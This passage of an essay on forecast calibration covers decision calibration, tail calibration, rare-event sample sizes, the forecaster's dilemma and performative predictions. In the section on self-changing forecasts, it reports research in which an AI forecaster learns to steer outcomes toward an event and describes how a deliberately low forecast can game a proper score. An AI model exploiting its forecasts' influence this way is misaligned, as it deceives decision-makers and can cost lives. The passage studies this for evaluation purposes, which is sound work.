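for every loss function $\ell$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that would be best for someone in the set who believed the forecasts. Here $y$ is the real outcome and $\hat y$ is an imaginary one that occurs with exactly the stated probability. The left side is the loss a trusting user expects, and the right side is the loss they get.

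Two guarantees follow, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises" (the average loss is what the user expected) and "no regrets" (the user could not have done better by treating the forecasts differently). In Zhao and colleagues' version, treating the forecasts differently means following the rule of another user in the set.

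The flood forecasts fail this test. A user who trusts them and uses the 5% threshold expects 10.9 floods and a loss of 218, but gets 19.9 floods and a loss of 398.

Whether forecasts pass depends heavily on which users are in the set, though. In the version where the forecaster also says 0.2% on the other 9,900 days, the same user expects to lose 416 and actually loses 398. If they are the only user in the set, the forecasts almost pass, even though this user fails to buy protection on the 100 days when they need it. Adding a second user with a threshold of 0.5% exposes the problem. If the first user followed the second user's rule and bought protection whenever the forecast was 1%, the forecasts would imply a loss of 496, but the real loss would be 298. Anyone who reads that a model is decision calibrated should therefore ask whose decisions the developers included.

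Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, included everybody's. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the most that any user could lose, on average per case, by taking the forecasts at face value instead of correcting them first:

$$\mathrm{CDL}=\sup_{u}\Bigl\{\max_{\sigma}\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\sigma(p),y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\sigma_u(p),y)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Here $u$ is a user's payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is any rule for turning forecasts into actions, and $\sigma_u$ is the rule that would be best if the forecasts were true. For yes/no events, CDL is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

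CDL and the expected calibration error are related by

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le2\,\mathrm{ECE},$$

but for a particular user they can come apart completely. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 40% when the true chance of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of 50%.

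CDL is a big improvement on an error score that takes no account of decisions, but it is still an average over all cases. For the flood forecasts it can't exceed $2\times0.0009=0.0018$. The user with the 5% threshold loses only 0.0005 a day on the scaled payoffs, but that is 100% of what corrected forecasts would have saved that user. For rare events, it is more informative to express a user's loss as a share of these potential savings.

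### Forecasts that fall close to the cut-off

ECE and CDL both jump when forecasts change slightly, for example from 60% to 59.999%. Many machine-learning researchers dislike this, so they have developed smooth measures such as the distance to calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated.

When someone acts only above a threshold, a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the decision. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Moving each forecast by 0.01 of a percentage point, to 50%, would make this forecaster perfectly calibrated, so the distance to calibration is tiny. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will carry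 it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one.

The same thing can happen in the tail. Suppose a forecaster says 4.9% in 500 cases where the true rate is 9%, and 5.1% in 500 cases where it is 1%. The distance to calibration is at most 0.001. The user with the 5% threshold protects the safer half and leaves the riskier half exposed, at an average total cost of 1,400. Ignoring the forecasts and never buying protection would have cost 1,000, and protecting only the riskier half would have cost 600.

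Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to such forecasts limits the damage, because users no longer systematically land on the wrong side of the threshold. However, if the distance to calibration is $\varepsilon$, the ECE and CDL after adding noise are on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so a distance of 0.0001 becomes an error of around 0.01. They also prove that no other method that corrects each forecast separately does substantially better.

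Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, put the general problem well. A measure is actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable if one can estimate it from a limited number of forecasts. ECE is actionable but not testable, and the distance to calibration is testable but not actionable. Their compromise, the Cutoff Calibration Error, looks at every interval $I$ of forecasts and reports the worst total error:

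$$\sup_{I}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

A low value guarantees that a user could not have done much better with any other rule that acts on high forecasts and not on low ones. That restriction seems reasonable, since someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% would also take one at 60%. They also show that recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape to past results, keeps this error low given enough data. Platt scaling, which fits a curve of fixed shape, may not do so even with unlimited data. The $\sqrt3$ correction used by some AI forecasters is also a curve of fixed shape.

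*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no calibration measure can both protect every user who takes forecasts exactly at face value and reliably approach zero on samples from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If every forecast is a different number, each one has a single outcome attached, so with hindsight one can always find a "correction" that would have predicted every outcome. The paper's solution is to have the user round each forecast to a grid before acting. Its new measure, SCDL, gives an upper limit on the loss of anyone who does this.

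This is probably the best measure available for ordinary probabilities, but it is much less useful in the tail. If SCDL is 0.01, the grid has steps of 1/128, or about 0.8%. The rounding is random, so a forecast of 0.1% becomes 0% about seven times in eight and 0.8% otherwise. A user who takes protection when the forecast is above 0.2% would therefore be taking it more or less at random. The guarantee limits their loss from trusting the forecasts to 0.04 per case, on a scale where the disaster is a loss of 1. But this user loses only 0.002 by taking protection, so the guarantee is worth nothing to them.

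### Can every user trust a calibrated forecast?

Gopalan and Hu include a theorem under the heading "Calibrated Predictions are Trustworthy". If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, then whatever the payoffs, no rule based on the forecasts does better on average than treating them as the true probabilities. This is because the event happens in, for example, 5% of the cases given a 5% forecast, so the best action at a probability of 5% is also the best on average for those cases. Conversely, if every user does best by trusting the forecasts, the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated.

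By the theorem, a family or a flood agency can trust a calibrated model only if two conditions hold. First, the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated on cases like the user's own, which a good record on tournament questions does not establish. Second, the payoffs must depend only on the action and the outcome. This condition fails if the model gives the same 5% forecast for a dam above a field and a dam above a hospital, and tends to overstate the risk for the field and understate it for the hospital.

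The user must also have no information other than the forecast. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that when users have their own opinion, even perfect calibration can leave the best decisions unreachable by any sensible rule. The table below shows how this can happen, using invented data for four equal-sized groups of patients.

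| Model's forecast of recovery | Recovery rate when the doctor is pessimistic | Recovery rate when the doctor is optimistic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the optimistic doctor's patients recover slightly more often overall (32.5% against 27.5%). But among those patients, the ones with the higher forecast do worse. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of recovery is above one in three, the optimistic doctor should treat at a forecast of 20% and not at 40%, which no reasonable doctor would do. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration solves the problem if the subgroups are defined by the user's own level of confidence.

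*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested, on 703 people, whether an AI's probabilities are more useful when they fit the user's own confidence. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card picked from the pile, and could revise their guess after seeing an AI's probability. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers biased which cards people saw, so that in one group people's confidence fitted badly with the AI's. When a first guess was wrong, people in the two better-matched groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Adjusting the AI's probabilities to the confidence of people in the badly matched group gained only about 2 points. So the fit between forecast and user matters, but this adjustment is not yet a very strong remedy for a poor fit.

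Even when every condition holds, the theorem is about an average over many cases. Gopalan and Hu remark that two calibrated forecasters may give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain because they average over different sets of days. In the brain injury example, a second model could give 5% for patients whose brains went without oxygen and 35% for accident victims. Both models would be perfectly calibrated, but for a patient whose brain went without oxygen, the original model gives 20% and the second gives 5%. A family with a threshold of 10% would continue treatment at 20% and stop at 5%. Calibration does not determine which forecast they should follow. The second model is better because it separates patients more finely, and a third might separate them further and give this patient 12%.

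Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration guarantees nothing about individual decisions, and that such guarantees are usually impossible. This is not a reason to reject forecasts, because if the family knows nothing except the forecast, their best guide is how often the outcome occurred among patients with the same forecast. But a doctor at the bedside nearly always knows something else about the patient.

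### The requirement

Anyone who provides a forecast for an irreversible decision should report how well calibrated the forecaster is near the user's threshold and in the relevant kind of case, not just an overall average. For the flood user, this means reporting the number of past forecasts, the average forecast and the observed frequency on each side of 5%, first for all days and then, if rapid snowmelt is the present danger, for days of rapid snowmelt. The range checked around the threshold has to be wide enough to include the errors that matter. The dangerous forecasts in the example were 1%, so checking only forecasts between 4% and 6% would have missed them. A sensible range runs from a tenth of the threshold to several times the threshold.

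The main objection is that this leaves too few forecasts in each subgroup. A hundred forecasts of 1% are enough to reveal a true rate of 10%. But if only ten of them concern the relevant kind of case, those ten will include no events about a third of the time, even at a true rate of 10%. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms, and *Measuring multi-calibration* found that subgroup scores are mostly noise unless adjusted for it. Someone who wanted to discredit or defend a forecaster could keep trying subgroups until one gave the desired result.

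The user can limit this by naming one or two kinds of case before seeing any results, and by insisting on counts as well as percentages. If the report then shows 10 forecasts and 0 events for one of those kinds, the user learns that nobody knows how well the forecaster does on such cases, which an average over 10,000 forecasts would hide.

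## Testing forecasts of rare events

Ten event-free forecasts are hardly any evidence about a rare risk. It isn't hard to work out how many would be enough.

### How many cases a small probability needs

Suppose a forecaster has given similar low probabilities to $n$ independent events, and none of them happened. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ puts the upper limit at

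$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred cases without an event support a claim that the rate is below 3%, and 300 support a claim that it is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if no events occur, about 4,700 if one occurs, and about 6,300 if two occur. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, 3,000 cases have a 78% chance of including at least one event.

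By this standard, the 498 ForecastBench questions on which Alur and colleagues tested their system could not support any probability below 0.6%, even if every question had concerned a rare event and none of the events had happened. The $\sqrt3$ correction turns a forecast of 1% into one chance in 2,900, and supporting that probability would require about 8,600 cases in which no event occurred.

These calculations assume that cases are independent. Suppose that 3,000 forecasts of dam failure cover 30 dams in each of 100 storms. If the dams in a storm always all hold or all fail, the record contains only 100 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Real dams are partly correlated, so their limit is somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the total number of cases, $m$ is the number in each cluster,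 and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in a cluster. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 forecasts are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and supporting "below 0.1%" would take 11,700 forecasts.

An easier test checks only whether a forecast of 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten. If the true rate is 1%, 300 cases will include at least one event 95% of the time. But exactly one event slightly favors the lower rate, because it has a 22% chance of occurring if the rate is 0.1% and a 15% chance if the rate is 1%. Exactly two events are about seven times as likely at the higher rate.

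### How scores treat a tenfold error

Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, or the reverse, worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081, about a fiftieth of the improvement Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten runs of their system. The expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.007 for the first error and 0.014 for the second.

Random variation can easily hide differences this small. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, both scores rank a forecaster who said 0.1% above one who correctly said 1%.

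The logarithmic score seems to be the more cautious of the two, since it penalizes the underestimate twice as heavily. But that comparison involves two different truths. For a risk that really is 1%, both scores are harder on someone who says 10% than on someone who says 0.1%:

| Expected penalty when the truth is 1% | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0081 | 0.000081 |
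| Logarithmic score | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, $\alpha=2$ | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The last two rows use a loss from Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They wanted to judge estimates of how often a language model produces a particular token (a word or part of one), when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate, the loss is

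$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The penalty is an integral over the probabilities $t$ between the truth and the estimate. The factor $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ is largest near zero, so errors toward zero are penalized more, and a larger $\alpha$ increases the difference. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives half the squared error. At $\alpha=1.5$, overestimating a given risk tenfold incurs the same penalty as underestimating it tenfold, and above 1.5 the underestimate incurs the larger penalty.

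The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when someone estimates exactly zero. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, assigning a 0% chance to a 1% risk incurs a penalty of about 990. Other estimates can still offset this severe penalty, whereas the expected logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

The loss is smallest when the estimate equals the truth, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so forecasters have no reason to misreport their estimates. But $\alpha$ affects which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher. Parulekar and Liu tested several estimation methods on three small language models. With $\alpha=1.5$, their method won on two models and tied on the third. With $\alpha=2$, it lost to an older method that tends to overestimate.

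A user should therefore choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results, and can base it on the cost of each mistake. In the second section's example, protection cost 1 and averted a loss of 500. Forecasting 0.1% when the truth was 1% was eight times as costly for that user as the opposite error, a ratio that an $\alpha$ of about 2.7 reproduces.

This improves on a score whose asymmetry nobody chose. It is easiest to use when someone knows the true probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu had a benchmark whose makers had run over four billion random inputs to find them. Nobody can find a dam's probability of failure that way. Replacing the true probability $q$ with the outcome, 0 or 1, still gives a proper score, but separating 0.1% from 1% takes as many cases as before.

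### Why counting only the disasters rewards exaggeration

Testing forecasts only on the cases where the event happened rewards exaggeration. People may do this because nothing happens after most low forecasts, but a forecaster who said "100%" every day would then get a perfect score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed how it misleads people even when the exaggeration is less blatant.

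In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that is pure chance. The skilled forecaster states the knowable part. A second forecaster always states the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", adds 2.5 standard deviations to the skilled forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
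|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist performs ten times worse than the skilled forecaster overall, but best of the three on extreme outcomes. Most outcomes in the top 5% are there partly because of luck that no honest forecast could have included, so testing only on those outcomes makes good forecasts look too low. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When skilled forecasters can know most of what will happen, they perform best even on extreme outcomes.

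Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket with perfect forecasts of each item's average daily sales. If a manager checks only the items that sold nothing today, every forecast checked will be too high for that day, because any item that ever sells has average sales above zero.

The same thing happens if evaluators count every case but give disasters extra weight. If a disaster counts $w$ times as much as a quiet day, a forecaster who believes $p$ gets the best expected Brier or logarithmic score by stating

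$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $w=100$, that is about 50%. (Lerch and colleagues quote the general version of this result, for forecasts of a quantity.)

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The scientists won their appeal, and the supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A seismologist who expects a trial after every missed earthquake, but none after a false alarm, has a strong reason to exaggerate the risk. Exaggerated forecasts can also cause deaths if officials respond by evacuating hospitals.

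To test calibration, evaluators need to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, they can collect all the 5% forecasts and check whether about one in twenty came true. Calibration does not determine what the average forecast should have been before the events that happened. A list of disasters that an AI forecaster correctly warned about is therefore very little evidence of calibration unless evaluators also know how often it gave the same warning and no disaster followed.

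Evaluators who care mostly about extremes can still emphasize them fairly. For a forecast distribution $F$ of a quantity such as a river's height, and an outcome $y$, one suitable score is

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz .$$

This score adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will the river stay at or below $z$?", with more weight on high values of $z$. It asks those questions every day, including days when the river stays low, so someone who always predicts a flood does badly. In the simulation, the skilled forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The first two scores are very close, a sign of how little information a tail contains. Putting more weight on the tail doesn't add data about it, and Lerch and colleagues also found that such weighted scores were generally no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at detecting which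 of two forecasts was wrong.

### Tail calibration

Officials deciding whether to flood a valley need to know both whether the river will top its banks and how high it will go. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for such a forecast to be reliable at the extreme. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly simpler definition, with a fixed threshold $t$ and two conditions.

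The condition on occurrence is that the outcome $Y$ passes the threshold as often as the forecasts imply on average:

$$P(Y>t)=\mathbb E[\,1-F(t)\,].$$

The condition on severity concerns the cases that do pass it. Let $F_t$ be the forecast distribution of the outcome, given that it exceeds $t$. Then for every $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\bigl(F_t(Y)\le u\mid Y>t\bigr)=u .$$

Half of all floods should be higher than the median of the forecast distribution of flood heights, and a tenth should fall in its top tenth. Allen and colleagues require both conditions to hold in the limit as the threshold approaches the highest possible outcome.

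Neither condition implies the other. A forecaster who always gives floods a third of their true probability can still be right about how high the water rises in a flood. Allen and colleagues describe the reverse case, a "misinformed forecaster", and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a river's daily peak above its normal level follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 meter on half of all days, when the ground is dry, and 2 meters on the other half, when it is wet. The forecaster knows these distributions but guesses at random which days are wet. The peak exceeds 10 meters on 0.34% of days, and the average forecast probability is also 0.34%, so the condition on occurrence holds. The two also match at every other threshold, which statisticians call marginal calibration. But over 99% of peaks above 10 meters happen on wet days, and the forecaster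 has called half of those days dry. When a peak exceeds 10 meters, the forecasts put the chance that it also exceeds 13 meters at 14% on average, but 22% of such peaks actually do.

Wessel and colleagues note that another common check, whether outcomes are spread evenly over the whole forecast range, doesn't guarantee tail calibration either. Strict calibration, which requires outcomes to follow a particular distribution whenever the forecaster issues it, does guarantee tail calibration. The misinformed forecaster fails this test, since on "dry" days it puts the chance of passing 10 meters at 0.0045% when the real chance is 0.34%. But an evaluator would need about 900 such days for a 95% chance of seeing even one flood, and Allen and colleagues say strict calibration is usually difficult to check.

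A good score does not show that a forecast gives extreme events the right probabilities. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and they extend this result to whole classes of scoring rules.

Wessel and colleagues tested whether models can be trained to be calibrated in the tail, using forecasts of UK wind speeds from simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models. Ordinary training did not make any of the three tail calibrated, even the more flexible ones. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but made the forecasts worse overall. That may be worthwhile for someone whose decision depends only on extremes. The method needs plenty of data, which weather forecasters have but developers of a model that forecasts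 wars or dam failures lack.

### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem

In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and Alexander counts this among their failed forecasts. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported a result from OpenAI on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day.

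The resolution rule matters a lot here. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof released in November 2026 would not count until then. Forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that an AI would meet these requirements before 2030. By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving one, and the median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040.

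Suppose someone had been 95% sure that these forecasters were calibrated on such questions, and had given the other 5% to the possibility that events of this kind happen half the time. If the proof counts as the 5% forecast coming true, this person should now be about 66% sure that the forecasters are calibrated. That is a big drop from a single outcome, but they should still think 5% was probably a reasonable forecast. If AI had solved nothing, their confidence would have risen only to 97%.

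People remember this forecast because of what happened next, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. Two Metaculus users, clearthis and Caracoa, had asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether this would happen before July 2025. The median of 73 forecasters was 1%. It did not happen, and that forecast gets little attention. A fair test would collect every forecast of around 5% about AI progress, whatever the result. If 4 out of 20 came true, that would be strong evidence of underestimation, since 4 or more of 20 independent events with a 5% chance each would happen less than 2% of the time.

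The available evidence is mostly about quantities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many forecasts that were too low, including some of Todd's own:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
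| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The researchers who answered a December 2024 survey were much further off about mathematics. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Problem was about 2054.

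If these forecasts were independent and each was meant to be as likely too high as too low, four out of four should be too low only one time in 16, and ten out of ten one time in 1,024. But the forecasts are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of Todd's numbers were a compromise between the faster trend and the older one. Anyone who made that compromise was bound to be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so ten such misses are closer to one mistake than to ten separate ones.

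Not everyone erred in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised this figure to about 75%. Todd adds that forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment have so far held up.

Still, the run of misses is fairly convincing evidence that the forecasters shared an error about the speed of AI progress, and it makes the 5% look worse than it would alone. They had also had time to correct the error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions a September 2025 paper that had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. A reader would be right to raise these forecasters' low probabilities for AI advances. The run is much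 weaker evidence about their low probabilities for dam failures, which do not depend on how fast AI improves.

### The requirement

Anyone who gives a low probability for use in an irreversible decision should state how many comparable resolved cases support it and the smallest probability those cases can support. For a system with 300 comparable cases and no events, a forecaster might write "0.1%; the record alone supports nothing below 1%". The forecaster should count cases that involve the same storm or rely on the same assumption as fewer than their raw number, and should exclude forecasts by an older version of the system unless there is reason to think the new version makes the same errors.

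For a user with a threshold of 0.2%, the record does not justify going without protection, but it doesn't show that the risk is above 0.2% either. The upper limit of 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not an estimate of the rate. A user who treated it as an estimate would buy protection against almost everything.

The best objection is that people often have good reasons for a small probability that do not come from a track record. People can know that a lottery ticket is unlikely to win without watching millions of draws, and an engineer who has inspected a dam knows more about it than they could learn from a count of other dams. Suppose an engineer's knowledge is equivalent to seeing 1,000 similar cases with one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. Adding the 300 event-free cases lowers the estimate to one in 1,300, or 0.077%.

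That estimate may well be the best available, and the requirement does not forbid using it. But more than three quarters of the evidence behind it is the engineer's judgment. If the engineer's estimate of 0.1% is really worth only 100 cases, the same calculation gives 0.025%, about a third as much. An official who sees only the final number can't tell how much it depends on the weight given to the engineer's judgment.

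## Forecasts whose outcome depends on the decision

Even a long record of resolved cases can mislead if people acted on the forecasts. Officials who drain a reservoir after a warning may prevent the failure it predicted, and doctors who withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis can make it come true. So a decision-maker needs a separate probability of the outcome under each available action, and a way to test those probabilities that isn't distorted by how people responded to the forecasts.

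### Unconditional, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma after cardiac arrest. Half have moderate brain injuries, and 40% of these patients would regain consciousness if treatment continued. The other half have severe injuries, and 4% of them would. Doctors can tell the two groups apart and continue treatment mostly for patients with moderate injuries. Every patient whose treatment they withdraw dies.

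| Injury | Patients | Treatment continued | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 500 | 400 | 160 |
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 164 |

Now a new patient arrives, and the forecaster doesn't know how severe the injury is. "How likely is recovery?" has three correct answers:

- The unconditional forecast is 164 out of 1,000, or 16.4%. It averages over whatever the doctors may do.
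- The conditional forecast, given that treatment continues, is 164 out of 500, or 32.8%.
- The causal forecast is 22%. This is how often patients would recover if doctors continued treatment for everyone, whatever the injury.

A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs the 22% forecast. The conditional forecast is too high because doctors tend to continue when the outlook is good, and the unconditional forecast is too low because it includes patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes the unconditional forecast as $P(Y)$, the conditional forecast as $P(Y\mid X)$, and the forecast the family needs as $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, where "do" means that someone sets $X$ instead of observing it.

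One can sometimes calculate a causal forecast from conditional ones. If $z$ is the kind of injury and $a$ the action,

$$P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_z P(Y\mid a,z)\,P(z)=0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.04=0.22.$$

This works only if $z$ includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery. If doctors also continued treatment when they noticed a slight movement that nobody recorded, the estimate will be too high.

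The unconditional forecast remains misleading even with more information about the patient. For a severe injury, the unconditional forecast is 4 out of 500, or 0.8%, but the chance with treatment is 4%. A family that would continue treatment for any chance above 2% would wrongly stop if it relied on the unconditional forecast.

The cost/loss rule from the second section already contains a causal forecast, since its $p$ is the probability of the loss if nobody acts. When acting reduces the risk without removing it, the rule becomes

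$$p_{\text{wait}}-p_{\text{act}}>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a dam has a 20% chance of failing if officials leave the reservoir full and a 1% chance if they lower it. If an AI forecaster assigns a 90% probability to officials lowering it, its unconditional forecast of failure should be $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times20\%=2.9\%$. If lowering the water costs 5% of the potential loss, officials who mistake 2.9% for the risk of leaving the reservoir full will leave it full, and the town below will face a 20% risk.

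The missile warning is partly an exception. Whether missiles are in the air now can't depend on how the government responds, so one probability is enough for that question. The probability of a wider war does depend on the response.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The 2.9% forecast for the dam is self-defeating because officials who rely on it make it wrong. A self-fulfilling forecast brings about the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on such effects, gives the example of a lender who charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, and the higher payments then cause the default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies how to make forecasts that influence outcomes and still count as valid.

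Proper scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that there is no such effect. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of recovering with treatment, and the doctors will withdraw it if the forecast is below 10%. A forecaster who honestly says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. One who says 1% will score 0.0001, because the doctors will withdraw treatment and the patient will die.

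An AI forecaster trained on the results of its own forecasts could learn to exploit their influence on outcomes, even if no one intended it to. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) trains a model to predict the outcome that would follow each prediction it might announce. A separate rule then chooses which prediction to announce. Changing that rule from maximizing accuracy to maximizing how often an event occurred led the same model to steer outcomes toward the event.

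Withdrawing treatment also removes the evidence that would show a prognosis was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma whose family and physician withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

The next table shows the effect of many such cases on a model's record. The model, again invented, gives half of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of recovery and the other half a 1% chance. The 40% forecast is right, but the 1% forecast should be 20%, an error the model could have learned from hospitals that already withdrew treatment from such patients. Doctors follow the model, except that 25 families with a 1% forecast insist on continuing treatment.

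| Forecast | Patients | Would recover if all treated | Treatment continued | Recovered | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 1% | 500 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 1% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated even though 95 people who would have recovered died. Its discrimination, commonly measured by the AUC, also looks better. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who recovered had a higher forecast than one who didn't, with ties counting half. It would have been 0.62 if doctors had treated everyone, and it is 0.80 when they follow the model. The only sign of the problem is that 5 of the 25 patients who stayed on treatment recovered, which an overall calibration score doesn't show.

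### Accurate models that cause harm

An accurate model can still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The center builds a model of six-month survival, which correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumors live longer, and reserves radiotherapy for those patients. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center treats the patients who benefit least.

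Suppose radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumors and from 68% to 70% for slow-growing ones. A model trained when everyone was treated will correctly predict 40% and 70%. Neither prediction shows how much treatment helps, which is 20 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second. Once the center stops treating fast-growing tumors, survival in that group falls to 20%, and the model separates the two groups better than before.

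If doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the model's predictions will look too high. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might drop a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the monitoring US and European regulators envision for medical AI mostly measures predictive performance.

They also consider a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after doctors start using it only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment doesn't change or the change doesn't affect the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after has therefore not improved anyone's treatment. This is a problem for approving decision tools on their calibration record, though the result doesn't apply to forecasts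 that leave the action unchanged.

### What the guidelines demand after cardiac arrest

Doctors have faced these problems for decades with patients who remain in a coma after their heart restarts. Most of the later deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. Doctors most fear a false positive, in which a test predicts a poor outcome for someone who would have recovered. The false-positive rate is the share of recoverable patients for whom the test makes this error.

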